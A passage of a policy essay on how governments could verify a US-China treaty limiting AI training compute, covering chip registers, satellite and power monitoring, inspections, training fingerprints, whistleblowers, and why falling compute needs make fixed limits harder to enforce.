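Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A government count should be better, because governments can also demand invoices and customs records that Epoch AI can't see.

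A sales record shows who bought the chips, but they may have moved since. Inspectors could visit a random sample of registered chips and check their serial numbers, and repeat these checks from the time the chips leave the factory until an owner destroys them. Owners would have to reveal where their data centres are, which is less sensitive than what they compute there. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

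Satellite images can help find data centres missing from the register. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, because thousands of chips in a fairly small building produce an unusual amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. A smaller site has cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or a hotel. Their figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it applies only when nobody is trying to hide the building.

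Electricity records can supplement satellite images, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Smelters and paper mills do too, so the records can only suggest where to look. Inspectors would also need the local power company to hand them over, while satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods by the access they require, because a suspected country can refuse some of them.

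### Checking what declared chips do

From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. They could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not move freely through the factory. Inspectors at a data centre would need to go inside, where they could count the chips, install cameras and check that nobody had opened sealed machines.

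None of this would let them determine what a running chip was computing. But they could confirm that a chip had no power, so a complete shutdown is much easier to verify than a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off the hardware as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. This would be expensive because the same data centres serve paying customers.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the computing itself. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short string that changes if the model changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The developer would keep the training code, the data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their fingerprints with these records. They would then repeat a few short stretches of the training and check whether they got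 nearly the same model.

Inspectors can catch a large breach by checking a small random sample of a developer's chips. Suppose a developer has declared 100,000 chips and secretly trains a model on 1,000 of them. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99 per cent chance of not being one of the 1,000. If they pick 300, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the secret run used only 100 chips, the same sample would find one only 26 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the chips used in the secret run have accurate records.

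That assumption is a weak point, and so are the developer's own records. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might invent records of a training run that never happened, to explain chips that were doing something else. Researchers have designed tests for such forgeries, but none is yet reliable enough for one government to use against another.

Repeating part of a training run also requires the model, the data and the code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting them with a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard, though nobody has built one yet. The developer would bring its files there, and the fingerprints would show that they were the ones it had used. The inspectors would bring their own secret tests, such as questions about biological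 weapons. A program that both sides had examined would run the tests and release only the result.

Monitors inside ordinary data centres could provide a separate check. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a device that samples the traffic between them can show whether that traffic fits the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that monitors the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. This avoids attaching a device to every chip or server, but it does not help find undeclared clusters.

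Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together or take samples apart to look for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues expect more difficulty, because a precise check might need one device for every chip, which means making and installing millions. The strongest versions would also require changes to the hardware around the chips. Power meters are simpler to install, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly constrain hidden computing. The readings work much better when inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

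The chips could also report on their own use. Some of the newest already offer confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data so that each sees only the result. According to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this with data they did not want to show one another. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but is not confident that it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

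Baker and colleagues give reasons for the same doubt. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. A hardware flaw usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that distrusts the manufacturer also can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

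China has already shown such distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. Some designs would go further than reporting and stop a chip from working unless it received regular permission. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept such a control on an American chip unless they shared control of the permissions.

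### What people can reveal

A large training project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 on the first Gemini models. Under a treaty, inspectors could meet staff regularly and in private, offer rewards, and restrict their questions to possible breaches. These methods need no new technology, so Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect such methods to be critical if governments need verification soon.

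An engineer who reports a secret state project to foreigners may go to prison. The treaty would have to require each country to make such reports legal, and people in China in particular might not trust that promise. A government could also give the work to a small, loyal team. This would be easier if AI did more of the engineering, although people would still have to build the data centre and supply the equipment.

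Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But spying reveals much more than whether a country is complying, and an agency may keep quiet about a breach to protect its source. Most countries can't monitor the United States or China themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could rely on the two rivals to expose each other, though this would fail if both rivals ignored the rules.

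### What is ready and what is not

For now, Sacks is largely right about limits on training. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but they expect this to change after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They deliberately made difficult assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces would use AI for work they wanted to keep secret.

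*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that most of the methods governments could use today are poor at verifying treaties, and that most of those that would suit a treaty still need research. The success of that research depends partly on funding, and there has been little. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach to off-chip monitoring, which is about the price of 140 H100 chips.

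Engineers have since begun to build prototypes. Amodo is testing network monitors and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes what fails as well as what works. The trials are small, and Amodo's description of them, written by one of the builders, contains no results.

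Five years is also much longer than the United States' lead, which Sacks puts at six to nine months. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on chip records, satellites, inspectors and informants. Together these might expose a very large secret project in time for the other side to respond, but they would probably miss a small one.

### Why a fixed limit gets harder to check

The minimum size of a prohibited project depends on how much computing the treaty forbids. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and in practice they get about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft leaves unregistered, would need about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, apparently mainly because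 they assume a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Compute for the same capability | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 965 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 20 months | 322 |
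| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.6 months | 107 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67 days | 36 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 22 days | 12 |

As training becomes more efficient, a capability that takes five years to train on 16 chips when the treaty begins takes about half a year on the same chips two years later, and about three weeks after four years. To hold back that capability, the treaty would have to lower its limits by two-thirds every year. Inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to detect. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training to avoid this, but such research can involve few people and few chips, so the ban would be harder to verify than the limit itself. Even without the ban, a treaty might slow gains in efficiency, since some of them come from large experiments that the limit would prevent.

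Even on the first day, a thousand chips are a tenth of the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is more than a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires. Verifying a limit that low therefore depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.

A higher limit is easier to verify but allows more dangerous models. Some drafts set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach that limit. Reaching it in nine or ten months would take about 100,000, and a project of that size is difficult to hide. But the same limit would permit a model trained with 15 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 10,000 chips could match a run that reaches the limit today in less than 11 months.

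Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold back a capability forever. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. On this view, a treaty could succeed even if its limit eventually became unenforceable, provided that hospitals and power companies had used the time to prepare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that governments would eventually have to test what models can do as well as count the compute used to train them.

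### What each side would have to expose

With about three-quarters of the leading computing power, the United States would have to declare more chips and open more buildings, and the same error rate would leave more of its chips uncounted. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of chips, 10,000 would be unaccounted for in a stock of 1 million, and 150,000 in a stock of 15 million. China could therefore reasonably ask for a more exact count in the United States than it allowed at home.

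American companies also have more secrets worth stealing. An inspector who copied the weights of a leading model could erase several months of its developer's lead, so the companies would have good reason to insist on sealed tests in a neutral data centre. Private ownership does not rule out inspections, since the United States already lets international inspectors into private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

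A following state has more reason than a leading one to fear that inspectors are spies. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this as espionage, and the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, did have more to lose by revealing its weakness. A Chinese chip register would reveal how many chips China's own factories produce and how many American chips arrived in breach of export controls. The United States could use both facts to tighten the controls. Before handing over the register, China would probably want a promise that nothing it declared would lead to penalties.

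Both countries would refuse to let inspectors examine military computers. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military bases and other sensitive sites, so that inspectors can enter the data centres without seeing those sites. Governments could start doing this now at little cost, whether or not they ever sign a treaty. But military data centres would remain an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run, and neither side has a good solution to that yet.

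Countries without large clusters have few secrets at stake and could do work that the two rivals wouldn't trust each other to do. One of them could host the neutral data centre, and others could supply inspectors. Baker and colleagues think that a third party could win both sides' trust more easily, but would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. They suggest mixed arrangements, such as a national verification office that employs citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

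These countries would also gain from the work. Inspectors from Kenya or Brazil would see for themselves whether the treaty was working and bring home skills that their own regulators need. The newsletter writer tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, wants Britain to specialise in verification, building on its AI Security Institute. Britain has the expertise, but Chinese officials would see it as an American ally rather than a neutral country. It could more plausibly develop equipment for both sides to take apart and examine than send the inspectors who use it.

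### Agreements that need little verification

A limit on AI training is among the hardest agreements to verify. Rules for AI weapons are even harder, and Harack and colleagues expect their verification to remain limited even after five years of work. At the other extreme, they think governments could already verify an agreement to contribute money or computing power to a shared project, because the partners would see how the project used these contributions. They think roughly the same is true of an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the danger that the recipient will misuse it.

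Compliance with several of the measures that the two governments have discussed, or could adopt, would be fairly easy to check. If a developer broke a ban on publishing model weights, the breach would be public. A country that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks will know whether it received a warning. Inspectors can test DNA suppliers by placing suspicious orders and seeing which suppliers fill them. These checks would miss some breaches, such as an intrusion that nobody discovers, but cheating by one country would not make the other fall behind in AI.

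Sacks himself has supported talks of this kind. In May 2026 he said the US and China might agree on cyber standards, since neither wants rogue actors to use AI for dangerous purposes, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He cited Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which has no verification, as an earlier success.
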